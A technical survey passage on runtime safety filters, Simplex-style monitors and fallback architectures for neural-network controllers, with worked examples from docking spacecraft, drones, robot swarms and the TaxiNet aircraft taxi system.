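In one experiment, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels and could turn at most 7.5 degrees per step, so its minimum turning radius was about 23 pixels. The shield used only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds. With the shield, the network learned faster and the car never crashed. Without it, the car was still crashing at the end of training. A very coarse model can therefore be enough when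 the requirement is simple.

The guarantee depends on that model including everything the real environment might do. If the environment makes a move that the model excludes, the system wins the game by definition, and the shield's guarantee no longer holds from then on. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method but argue that it is unavoidable, because without one nobody can know which actions are unsafe. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) addresses environments whose workings are unknown, but it also builds its shield from a safety game on a finite model.

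### A neural docking controller behind a filter

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) measured how often such filters act and their drawbacks. In the simulation, a neural network controls the thrusters of a 12-kilogram spacecraft that starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another. To dock, the spacecraft has to come within 20 m of the other at less than 0.2 m/s. An active set invariance filter enforces a speed limit that falls with distance, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. Because the limit at 20 m is above the docking speed, the filter limits the approach speed but does not guarantee a successful docking.

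Ten networks were trained in each of several ways, and each network was tested 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The table gives averages for two-dimensional docking with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The second column is the average number of corrected steps divided by the average length of a run.

| Training | Steps corrected | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps over the limit per run, filter off |
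|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 65% | 61.0% | 37.1% | 126 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 17% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 1.2 |
| Filter, no penalty | 88% | 95.7% | 23.2% | 127 |
| Filter, penalty for corrections | 39% | 93.3% | 79.7% | 153 |

For the networks in the second row, the filter lowered success by less than one percentage point and made runs 3 percent longer. It corrected about 135 steps per run, although without it the same networks broke the limit in only about one step per run. Most of the corrections were therefore unnecessary, and they occurred because the filter intervenes before the boundary. The corrections were also small, averaging 0.24 where each thrust command can range from −1 to 1.

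In three dimensions, Hamilton and colleagues also tested a filter that finds its safe set by simulating a backup controller instead of using a formula, and this filter hurt performance much more. Networks trained with a penalty for violations docked in 79.6 percent of runs without the filter and in 3.4 percent with it. The filter corrected the command at every step. Networks trained in three other ways had identical average scores and run lengths when the filter was on, which suggests that the filter alone was controlling the spacecraft.

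### Training with the filter on and running with it off

The third row of the table covers networks trained with a filter on. When Hamilton and colleagues switched the filter off, success fell from 95.7 to 23.2 percent, and the spacecraft broke the speed limit in 127 of the 137 steps of an average run. With the filter on, an average run took 327 one-second steps. A spacecraft that started 125 m away and flew exactly at the speed limit would need about 311 seconds to reach the 20-metre line. The networks had apparently learned to command more speed than the limit allowed, while the filter held the spacecraft at the limit.

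Training does not discourage a network from issuing unsafe commands if the reward is the same whether or not the filter corrects them. Alshiekh and colleagues note that if the learner credits an unsafe action with the reward for the safe action that replaced it, the unsafe action can become part of the best policy. They also consider penalising the unsafe action, but say that the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

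Hamilton and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points for each correction, which reduced dependence on the filter, but not reliably. In two dimensions, the penalised networks still docked in 79.7 percent of runs without the filter, but they broke the speed limit in even more steps. In three dimensions, success rates showed little sign of dependence, at 88.6 percent with the filter and 89.1 percent without it. Whether a network came to depend on the filter varied with the random seed used in training. Simplex switching based on a formula for the safe set led to less dependence than filtering. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because it intervenes later, which leaves the network more to explore.

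The scores also suggest that the filter may not always enforce the speed limit. With the filter on, the networks in the third row scored −18.8 on average, although nearly all of their runs succeeded. The penalty is only 0.001 points for each correction and one point for a failed run, so most of the deficit must come from the penalty of at least 0.1 points for each step above the speed limit. The networks probably exceeded the limit only slightly, since their runs took about as long as flight at the limit would. One possible cause is the one-second interval between commands, during which a condition derived for continuous time can fail. The tables count violations only for runs without the filter, so they don't show whether the filter kept the networks within the limit.

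For a safety argument, a network trained this way and its filter are a single system. If the filter fails or an engineer disables it, the network left in control may be much less safe than one trained without a filter. Tests of the combined system do not reveal this, so engineers need to test the network alone as well. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) demonstrates a learned inspection controller with the same type of filter, using drones in place of spacecraft.

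### Sensor error and attacked cameras

The barrier condition so far assumes that the filter knows the state exactly. If sensors only establish that the state lies in some set S, the command has to satisfy the condition for every state in that set:

min over x in S of [∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x))] ≥ 0.

When the braking car's sensors measure a distance of 11 m to the wall and a speed of 10 m/s, the car could actually be 10.5 m away and moving at 10.2 m/s, given the sensor errors from the Simplex example. In that state, h is only 0.096. With k = 10, the filter therefore requires braking at 4.5 m/s², but it would let the car coast if the measurements were exact.

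Finding this minimum can take too long during operation. A common shortcut is to evaluate the condition at the estimated state and require a margin above zero that is large enough to cover the error. Measurement-robust barrier functions do this with a margin that can vary with the state. Both methods need an error bound, which is hard to obtain for a camera network.

In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) compute part of the bound during operation. They assume an attacker can change each pixel by at most a known amount. A neural network verifier then bounds the network's output over every image the attacker might have started from. Adding the network's ordinary estimation error gives a box that contains the true state.

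The filter then uses a function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which extends the safety game to continuous states. If c(x) is the distance to the nearest safety limit, V is the smallest such distance that the best control can guarantee against the worst disturbances. It satisfies

V(x) = min(c(x), max over u, min over d, of V(next state)),

where d is the disturbance. The filter accepts a command if V stays non-negative for every state in the box and every disturbance. Otherwise it picks the command with the best worst case.

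Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s on a runway 20 m wide. A network estimated the aircraft's position from images of 8 by 16 pixels. Changing each pixel by at most 0.021 was enough to steer the unfiltered aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and the computation took 0.032 seconds of each 0.1-second interval. Between 233 and 236 m along the runway, the box of possible states extended beyond the safe set, so the aircraft might already have been unable to stay on the runway. The filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, and all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the images remained safe.

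The proof covers this situation because a hard right turn was the best response to every dangerous state in the box. If the box had reached both edges of the runway, no single turn would have been best for every dangerous state in it. The theorem therefore assumes that the box is small enough for one direction to be safe throughout, and the system must check this during operation. The proof also applies only to a single control input, though some systems split into parts with one input each.

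Rober and colleagues also assume a fixed bound on how far the network's output for an unaltered image can be from the truth, and say that engineers can determine it by calibration after training. The verifier proves what the network outputs for slightly altered images, but it does not prove this bound. A finite set of images cannot establish the bound for every image the aircraft might encounter, so the guarantee depends on a measured error limit as well as on the proof about the attack.

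Rober and colleagues also compared their filter, *GUARDIAN*, with three barrier-function filters that allow for measurement error, on a system with a single state variable. Under the weaker of two attacks, two of the barrier filters stayed safe but were more cautious than *GUARDIAN*, and the third broke the safety limit. Under an attack twice as strong, the measurement-robust filter's optimisation failed to find a command, while *GUARDIAN* kept the system safe. The comparison shows that large errors can defeat barrier filters, but results from one simple system are weak evidence for a general ranking. Rober and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three barrier filters was designed to resist attacks.

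### Finding h, actuator limits and model error

*Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) identifies finding a suitable h and respecting actuator limits as the two main difficulties in deploying barrier filters. The choice of h is not obvious even for the car. The gap is non-negative whenever the car has not crashed, but it changes at the rate −v, which does not include the acceleration, so the filter could not influence that rate directly. By the time the condition failed, the car would often be going too fast to stop. High-order barrier functions deal with this by also using further derivatives of h.

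For larger systems, engineers can compute V on a grid of states and use it as the safety function, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the taxiing aircraft's three variables require a million points, and six variables would require a trillion. The simulation of fifteen F-16s in the black-box Simplex study had 240 variables. Some researchers train neural networks to serve as barrier functions, but then need evidence that the networks satisfy the barrier conditions.

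*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a convex set that some control can always keep the system inside. Methods for computing such sets handle many constraints well, but filters based on them usually act only at the boundary. The paper derives the barrier function h from how far the set would have to shrink or grow for its boundary to pass through the current state. A single parameter then determines how early the filter intervenes. The paper also offers a learned approximation for systems with little computing time, but the guarantee applies only to the exact version.

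Actuator limits can leave the quadratic programme without a solution, so the filter has no safe command to return. The car's h avoids this because it includes the braking limit, so full braking satisfies the condition in every safe state. Several requirements can also rule out a solution together even if each is achievable alone, as when a car has to brake for an obstacle but also keep its distance from a truck close behind. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for whether a solution exists throughout a region of states, and identifies conflicts that tuning the filter cannot remove. Its results cover linear systems, and mostly requirements that are linear in the state.

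The barrier condition also depends on the model through f and g. If the wet road allows braking at only 4 m/s², a car that coasts for one interval at 11 m and then brakes fully will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s. Under Simplex, it would brake at once and hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s. The filter changes the network's command less by using up the last metre of margin, which would have absorbed some of the model's error. As with Simplex, designing for the weakest expected braking restores the guarantee if the assumed limit is correct. A smaller k makes the filter act earlier, but this only adds margin.

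## SOTER: composing protected modules in one drone

A Simplex switch or a filter guards a single controller, but a working robot usually contains several unverified components. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a drone that patrols a small city. A planner computes waypoints to the next target, a motion controller flies the drone between them, and the drone has to land before its battery runs out. The planner comes from a third-party library, and the motion controller is either an open-source autopilot or a program learned from data. In tests without protection, the autopilot overshot at high speed and hit obstacles, and the learned controller sometimes strayed dangerously from a figure-of-eight course.

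SOTER, a programming language with its own compiler, puts each untrusted component in a separate module with its own switch. A single switch around all the drone's software would need one fallback that can plan, fly and land, and one recoverable set that covers the states of every component.

### When a module is well formed

A module contains an untrusted advanced controller, a fallback controller and a monitor. The advanced controller can be any component that produces an output, including a planner. The programmer also supplies a safe set S, a smaller inner set S₀ and a period Δ. Every Δ seconds, the monitor applies this rule:

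- If the advanced controller is in charge and some sequence of commands could take the system out of S within 2Δ, switch to the fallback.
- If the fallback is in charge and the state lies in S₀, switch to the advanced controller.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

Desai and colleagues call a module well formed if it meets these conditions:

- The monitor runs every Δ seconds. Both controllers run at least that often and publish to the same output channels.
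- Under the fallback, a system that starts in S stays in S forever.
- From every state in S, the fallback eventually brings the system into S₀ and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- From every state in S₀, the system stays in S for the next 2Δ, whatever commands it receives.

These conditions imply that the system never leaves S. If the advanced controller passes a check, no command can take the system out of S within the next 2Δ. The next check comes Δ later, when at least Δ of that time remains. If this check fails, the fallback runs at least once before the time runs out, and from then on it keeps the system in S. The advanced controller regains control only when the state is in S₀, so it again starts with a margin of 2Δ. The requirement that the fallback eventually reaches S₀ ensures that the advanced controller regains control, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

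If the braking car is moving at 10 m/s and can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², then in 0.2 s (2Δ, with Δ = 0.1 s) it can cover up to 2.04 m and reach 10.4 m/s. It would then need 10.82 m to stop, so the monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge only if the gap is at least 12.86 m. At 12.9 m the check passes. If the car then accelerates at the full 2 m/s², it is 11.89 m from the wall at the next check, which fails. Even if the fallback takes the full 0.1 s to send its first command, the car stops 4 cm short of the wall.

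The one-step Simplex check accepted the same acceleration at 11.41 m. SOTER's monitor needs more room because it allows for a delay before the fallback acts and assumes the worst possible command instead of examining the proposed one. As a result, the proof only requires the advanced controller to have a known range of outputs.

The condition on the fallback requires every state in S to be recoverable, which is stricter than requiring that the drone has not crashed. Desai and colleagues describe S for the motion controller as the space outside the obstacles. Read literally, this includes a drone flying at full speed a few centimetres from a wall, which no fallback could save. SOTER relies on separate reachability tools to find a suitable set and fallback.

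### Three modules and one mission

The composition theorem guarantees that if every module is well formed, all their safety invariants hold simultaneously. It requires that the modules share no components and that no two publish to the same output channel, since otherwise one module could overwrite another's fallback command. The theorem does not restrict inputs, because the analysis of each module allows for any behaviour by the rest of the system, and connecting the other modules only rules out some of that behaviour.

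In the drone, the planner's module guarantees that the planned path does not pass through an obstacle. Desai and colleagues deliberately added bugs to the planner so that some of its paths did. The motion module guarantees that the drone follows the path closely and hits nothing. The battery module takes the plan from the planner and normally passes it on unchanged, but when the charge runs low it substitutes a plan for landing. It switches when

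b − c < L,

where b is the present charge, c the most that any commands could use in 2Δ, and L the charge needed to land from the drone's maximum height. The normal plan resumes only when the charge is above 85 percent. Together, the three guarantees mean that the drone neither collides with an obstacle nor crashes because of an empty battery.

However, the battery module depends on the motion module in a way that the theorem's interface rules do not capture. The battery module's fallback produces a landing plan that only the motion module can fly. If the motion module could behave arbitrarily, the drone might hover until the battery was empty. The battery guarantee therefore also requires the motion module to complete any landing, including one under its slower fallback, using no more charge than L. Desai and colleagues allow a module's analysis to assume a more restricted environment, but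 then someone has to prove that the other modules provide it.

When one SOTER module switches to its fallback, it may need another module to switch too, because it relies on a guarantee that only the other module's fallback provides. The SOTER paper acknowledges this problem but leaves coordinated switching to future work. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed combining Simplex with assume-guarantee contracts, so that several switches coordinate to protect a property of the whole system.

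### Thirty-four crashes in 104 hours

On a short course between four points, the drone took 10 seconds on average with the unprotected autopilot, 14 seconds with the protected motion module and 24 seconds with the fallback alone. Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight with all three modules, covering about 1,500 km between random targets. The advanced controllers flew the drone more than 96 percent of the time. Fallback controllers intervened 109 times to avert a possible failure, but the drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours.

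In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly but the operating system did not run the fallback in time. This broke the timing condition, which the proof uses to conclude that the fallback acts within Δ of the switch. In the braking-car example, a delay of one more period turns a stop 4 cm short of the wall into a collision at about 3.8 m/s. The crashes are consistent with the theorem, but they contradict the paper's claim that the experiments ensured safety.

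Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes, but they did not test this. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, even repeating the 104 hours without a crash would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is at most one crash per 35 hours. A proof that the fallback always meets its deadline would be much stronger evidence.

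Nesti and colleagues built their pendulum and rover with this problem in mind. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, divides one chip into two isolated parts. The neural network runs under Linux in one part, and the monitor and fallback run in the other, typically under a real-time operating system. This isolation prevents a slow or compromised neural network from taking processing time from the fallback. The hypervisor also bounds the communication delay between the two parts.

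### Ulgen's fixed order of execution

*ULGEN* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of SOTER's timing problem to its design. SOTER runs the monitor and both controllers as separate processes, and the monitor decides which controller's output takes effect. If several processes are due at the same moment, nothing determines which runs first. Ulgen, SOTER's successor, runs the monitor's decision and the chosen controller as a single step that no other part of the program can interrupt.

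Ulgen's developers compared it with SOTER on a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to stop at a given position. With one processing thread, both systems always stopped the robot in time. With two threads, SOTER failed in 82 of 100 runs and Ulgen in none. This is strong evidence that the order of execution matters, although the developers were testing their own system on only one simple task.

Ulgen also allows more than two controllers in a module, for instance for different weather conditions. A module can run when a message arrives instead of at fixed intervals, and urgent messages, such as a request to recharge, go to the front of the queue. To test a larger system, Yalcinkaya and colleagues gave a patrolling robot a motion controller that turned left at random a fifth of the time. A search program varied the starting positions of the robot and its charger to try to make the battery run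 out, but the battery never ran out in 100 simulations. The random controller still accounted for 46 percent of the motion commands in normal operation.

Ulgen still uses ordinary operating-system timers, so the whole step can run late even though its parts run in the right order. The compiler also does not check that the fallback is safe or that the advanced controller hands over in time, so the programmer must ensure both.

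Ulgen's composition theorem covers modules contained in state machines, which are programs that run concurrently. It requires that different state machines share no variables, and that modules within one state machine share variables only if they have the same safety invariant. These rules prevent one module from overwriting another's data, but one module's actions can still physically affect what another module protects. For example, position and battery charge can be separate variables, but driving drains the battery, so the battery module's proof has to account for driving.

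### Several vehicles

Vehicles that share no software can also affect each other physically. Suppose one car follows another at 10 m/s with a gap of 0.8 m, and its monitor assumes that the front car will keep its speed, as the racing-car monitor of Musau and colleagues does. The front car's fallback then brakes at 5 m/s² for an obstacle. The rear car's fallback brakes equally hard but starts 0.1 s later, so it needs 1 m more to stop and hits the front car. Each fallback works under its own assumptions, but the front car's fallback violates the assumption that the rear car's safety depends on.

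Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, address this by proving safety for pairs of robots. Each robot has its own switch and uses only its own state and the states of nearby robots. If two robots are a distance D apart and approach each other at speed w, and each can accelerate at up to a, the pair is recoverable if

D − w²/(4a) ≥ d,

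where d is the minimum separation. The divisor is 4a instead of the usual 2a because both robots brake.

The barrier condition for the pair limits a combination of their commands, p·u₁ + q·u₂ ≤ b. Neither robot can check this alone, because it does not have the other's command. Mehmood and colleagues therefore require one robot to ensure p·u₁ ≤ b/2 and the other q·u₂ ≤ b/2, which add up to the original condition. The robots need no messages to coordinate their commands, but the split rules out some safe combinations, such as one robot braking hard while the other continues.

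The monitor switches to the fallback when the worst commands by both robots could make the pair unrecoverable within one control period. The two robots apply the same test to the same distance and speeds, so both switch when they come too close. The fallback chooses a command that satisfies its robot's half of the condition for every neighbour. Under the theorem, no pair ever collides if every pair starts in a recoverable state and every robot follows these rules. The theorem also assumes that the robots are identical and measure their neighbours accurately.

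In a 50-second simulation of 15 robots, simple flocking rules alone repeatedly brought robots closer than the minimum separation. With the switches, the robots maintained that separation, and the fallbacks were active only 2.47 percent of the time. This was a single run from one starting arrangement, so the safety claim has to rest mostly on the theorem.

The theorem needs a further condition, because a robot may have no command that satisfies its half for every neighbour. Take three robots on a straight track with the flock's limits, a maximum acceleration of a = 5 m/s² and a minimum separation of d = 2 m. The middle robot is at rest, and the other two approach it from opposite sides at 2 m/s, each 2.3 m away. Each pair needs 0.2 m to brake if both robots accelerate apart at the limit, and it has 0.3 m, so both pairs are recoverable. But the middle robot cannot move away from both neighbours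 at once. The outer robots need 0.4 m each to stop, which leaves them 3.8 m apart. They would have to be 4 m apart for the middle robot to keep the minimum separation from both, so no set of commands can keep all three safe. Mehmood and colleagues do not prove that a suitable command always exists, and checking every pair separately does not establish it.

Fallbacks can also conflict within one robot. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020), in *SOTER on ROS*, simulated two delivery robots with separate monitors for collisions, a permitted area and battery charge. If both robots were heading for the same destination, the collision fallback made one wait. The battery fallback sent a robot to its charger, so a robot could not follow both fallbacks at once. The programmers therefore ranked the fallbacks by hand, with collisions first, the permitted area second and the battery last. Under this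 ranking, a robot that waits long enough can run out of charge even though its battery fallback is correct.

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a review by Belter and Głąbowski, describes the same problem in telephone networks. One controller may use more resources to increase throughput while another cuts them to save energy. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they can degrade the service. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and checking during operation whether another controller has invalidated them.

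## TaxiNet: analysing an aircraft taxi system around an unverified vision network

The composition theorems for drones and robots assume that each monitor has access to the state it checks. In many systems, that information comes from the learned component itself. In Boeing's experimental taxi system, for example, a camera photographs the taxiway, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates where the aircraft is, and a controller uses the estimate to steer along the centre line.

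TaxiNet is a 24-layer network that takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line. For safety, Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centre line, because beyond that it leaves the taxiway, and to keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line, because it would be hard to manoeuvre from a larger angle. On a test set of 11,108 images, the network's average error was about 1.2 m in position and 7.9 degrees in heading.

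Other researchers use the name TaxiNet for different test problems. *SAVER* (2024), for example, uses a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s, a different controller and artificial noise in the images. Results from one version therefore do not carry over to another. The two studies below, both from 2023 and by largely the same team, concern Boeing's system. One derives a condition on the network's output that guarantees safety, and the other estimates how often the system would break its requirements.

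### Computing the weakest assumption

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the assume-guarantee rule with the controller and the aircraft as M₁ and the camera and the network as M₂. In their 2018 work on the braking system, Păsăreanu and colleagues planned to build the assumption A from proofs about the network. The 2023 study instead computes A from M₁ alone, by working out which sequences of estimates could lead to a violation.

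To keep the model finite, the analysis divides the taxiway into strips and the heading into three ranges. The coarsest version has left, centre and right strips, with the centre strip extending 2.7 m to either side of the centreline. A heading within about 11.7 degrees of the centreline counts as straight. The network therefore has nine possible outputs, and the controller responds to them as follows.

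| Reported strip | Reported heading: left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

In the aircraft model, an aircraft that is heading straight and turns right moves one strip to the right and ends up heading right. If it then goes straight, it moves another strip to the right. If it turns left instead, it stays in the same strip and ends up heading straight. Turning further in the direction it is already heading breaks the 35-degree limit.

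Păsăreanu and colleagues first check the model with a perfect network and find no violations, so any danger must come from wrong estimates. Their algorithm then computes the assumption in five steps.

1. It combines the models of the controller and the aircraft and adds an error state for any violation. It hides the controller's commands, so that only true positions and the network's estimates remain visible.
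2. It moves the errors backwards. If a hidden command or an update of the true position leads to the error state, the state before it becomes an error too. The network cannot prevent such steps, so the assumption has to forbid the estimate that came before them.
3. It merges states that the visible steps cannot tell apart. A merged state counts as an error if any of its members is one.
4. It adds a harmless extra state for sequences that the controller and aircraft can never produce, so that the assumption does not restrict them.
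5. It removes the error state and every transition into it.

The result is an automaton that accepts exactly the permitted sequences. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that it is the weakest assumption when the true positions are visible, so the complete system is safe if and only if the camera and the network satisfy it. A stronger assumption would also guarantee safety, but it would reject some networks with which the system would be safe.

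### Tracing the seven states

On the coarsest grid, the assumption on the network's estimates has seven states, one for each true strip and heading that the aircraft can reach from its starting point in the centre. The table below replaces the nine possible estimates with the three commands they trigger, and "forbidden" marks a command that would break a requirement.

| Strip and heading | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
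|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | centre, straight | left, left | right, right |
| Right, right | forbidden | right, straight | forbidden |
| Right, straight | right, straight | centre, left | forbidden |
| Centre, left | left, left | forbidden | centre, straight |
| Left, left | forbidden | forbidden | left, straight |
| Left, straight | left, straight | forbidden | centre, right |
| Centre, right | right, right | centre, straight | forbidden |

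Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, but the network reports a heading to the left. The controller turns right, which moves the aircraft to the right strip, heading right. No single estimate can break a requirement from the starting state, but from this new state only a left turn is safe. If the network now reports "centre, straight", the controller will go straight on and the aircraft will leave the taxiway. If it reports "right, straight", the heading is wrong but the controller still turns left, so the assumption permits this estimate.

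The assumption is useful as a specification for the network because it allows harmless errors. For example, when the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 m right of the line and heading right, three of the nine answers are acceptable, although only one is correct. A second algorithm extracts such a rule for every state. Engineers can check the rules on single labelled images instead of sequences, and a network that satisfied them for every image would satisfy the whole assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible to prove, so they propose using the rules for training and testing.

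The assumption stays small on finer grids. With three strips, it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 strips, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model, and the computation took about 82 seconds on a laptop. The count of 301 fits the pattern of the three-strip example. There are 303 combinations of strip and heading, and the aircraft can reach all except the leftmost strip with a heading to the right and the rightmost strip with a heading to the left.

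### A monitor without access to the true position

Since nobody can prove that the network satisfies the assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues turn the assumption into a monitor. The monitor follows the sequence of estimates through the automaton and stops the system before a forbidden command takes effect. It can't use the aircraft's true position, which the network is there to estimate, so the researchers compute a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates.

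Such a monitor is never more permissive than one with access to the true position, and it is often stricter. The same sequence of estimates can fit several true positions, and the monitor has to forbid any estimate that would be dangerous in one of them. Suppose the aircraft might start in either the centre or the right strip, heading straight. A monitor with access to the true position could allow a right turn from the centre, but one with only the estimates has to forbid it, because the same turn from the right strip would take the aircraft off the taxiway. In some systems, no rule based on estimates alone can guarantee safety, and the computed assumption then permits nothing.

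In the TaxiNet example, the restriction has no drawback. The aircraft starts in a known state and its model moves exactly as commanded, so the monitor can compute the true position from the commands that the estimates trigger, a method called dead reckoning. The monitor cannot infer the position from the estimates themselves, because the analysis allows them to be arbitrarily wrong.

The guarantee therefore holds for any network, any lighting and any attack on the camera, but only if the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts. In this model, the aircraft would not need a camera, because it could stay on the centre line by always going straight. A real aircraft needs one because wind, tyres and the slope of the surface push it off course. If the model allowed wind to push the aircraft one strip sideways at any time, no monitor that received only arbitrary estimates could keep it on the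 taxiway. The monitor would need some evidence about the true position, either from another sensor or from measurements of how often the network is right.

### Replacing the network with a table of error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, use such measurements to replace the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. The rest of the system is unchanged, except that the taxiway now has five strips of 3.2 m each. The whole system becomes a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability of a violation over all possible runs. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*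 (2021) had already combined such tables with model checking.

Developers routinely make these tables, called confusion matrices, by running a network on labelled images and counting its answers. The method treats the network as a black box, and the size of the table depends only on the number of possible answers, so it works for networks of any size. The following table shows the results for heading from the 11,108 images.

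| True heading | Images | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network classifies the heading range correctly in 70 percent of images and the strip correctly in 62 percent. It often classifies a straight heading as left, which makes the controller turn right, and it then identifies the resulting heading to the right only about half the time. It rarely places the aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that it does not make this error, but their table shows eight cases in about 6,000 images from the two strips next to the centre.

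The quickest way off the taxiway takes three moves. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The controller turns right if the network reports the centre strip and a heading to the left, which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. It also turns right if the network reports a strip on the left and a heading that is not to the right, which adds 0.010. The aircraft is now one strip to the right of the centre, heading right. The probability that the controller goes straight on is 0.199 here and 0.172 in the next strip, after which the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Multiplying the steps gives

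0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091.

The corresponding path to the left adds less than 0.0001, so the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three moves in about 0.9 percent of runs. The model checker does the same calculation for longer runs, which have far too many paths to list. It took less than a tenth of a second for a run of 29 moves.

This calculation multiplies the probabilities for strip and heading because the model treats errors in the two outputs as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed independence for simplicity and note that a single table covering both outputs would be more precise.

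### Confidence intervals for the result

The entries in the table are estimates from a finite set of images. For example, the network recognised 1,017 of 1,972 headings to the right, or 51.6 percent, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 49 to 54 percent for the true rate. Each entry has an interval like this, and errors in several entries can add up.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use a tool called FACT to carry this uncertainty through to the final answer. FACT first treats the entries as unknowns and derives a formula for the probability of a violation. It then computes intervals for the unknowns that all hold simultaneously with a chosen confidence, say 99 percent, and searches within them for the formula's lowest and highest values. These two values bound the violation probability at that confidence.

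This step is far slower than the original calculation. With a limit of two hours, the tool could not handle runs of more than three moves. Even for these short runs, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out every error that never occurred in the data, in effect assuming its probability was zero. For example, the network never placed any of the 629 images from the rightmost strip to the left of the line, but this shows only that the probability of that error is below about 0.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Including the unobserved errors made very little difference in the one case they could compute both ways, but that run had only two moves. For runs of realistic length, the analysis gives a single estimate without a confidence interval.

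### A guard mined from the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues also add a guard that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. They ran the network on a separate set of 5,554 images and recorded the activity of the 160 units in its three dense layers, which process the image features just before the output. A decision-tree program then searched for patterns in this activity that occurred only when the estimate was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. One resulting rule, made up of eight inequalities on individual units, applied to 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them.

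During operation, the system evaluates the selected rules while the network processes an image, so the check adds little computation. Unlike the error table, the check requires access to the network's internals. If an image matches a rule, the system discards the image and takes another. After ten rejected images in a row, the system aborts.

The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images, or 18 percent. Accuracy on the remaining images rose from 70 to 76 percent for heading and from 62 to 66 percent for position. These gains are modest, and the guard still accepts many wrong estimates, but a violation occurs only after several errors close together, so the guard improves safety more than accuracy. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their results without listing the values, but the transition probabilities they publish give the following figures.

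| Violation | 3 moves, no guard | 3 moves, guard | 29 moves, no guard | 29 moves, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% | 21% | 14% |
| Exceeds 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.8% | 25% | 13% |

The guard halves the risk in short runs. In long runs, it reduces the total risk from 46 to 27 percent, which is still much too high for an aircraft. These figures come from a simplified model that doesn't specify how long a move takes, so they are better evidence of the guard's benefit than of how a real aircraft would taxi.

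In the model, each image has an independent 17.9 percent chance of rejection, so the probability of ten rejections in a row, which trigger an abort, is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues interpret this low figure as a sign that the abort mechanism works well. But the camera takes the ten images from the same place within a short time, so if low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine as well. In the extreme case where every rejection has a lasting cause, the abort probability at a given position is 17.9 percent, about five million times the model's figure.

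### Errors that come in clusters

The whole analysis assumes that each estimate is independent of the previous ones, given the aircraft's true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption, but consecutive images share shadows and dirt on the lens, and the table does not show which errors occur together.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a better network errs on 1 percent of images and the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three errors in a row. If errors are independent, the probability that three given images are all wrong is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that all the errors occur in glare, that glare is present 2 percent of the time and lasts for many images, and that the network errs on half of the images it affects. The overall error rate is still 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 percent, so the table looks exactly the same. But the probability of three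 errors in a row is now

0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.0025,

which is 2,500 times higher. More generally, if the error rate e varies with conditions that last for a whole run, the probability of k errors in a row is the average of eᵏ. This is never less than the kth power of the average error rate, and the gap widens as k grows.

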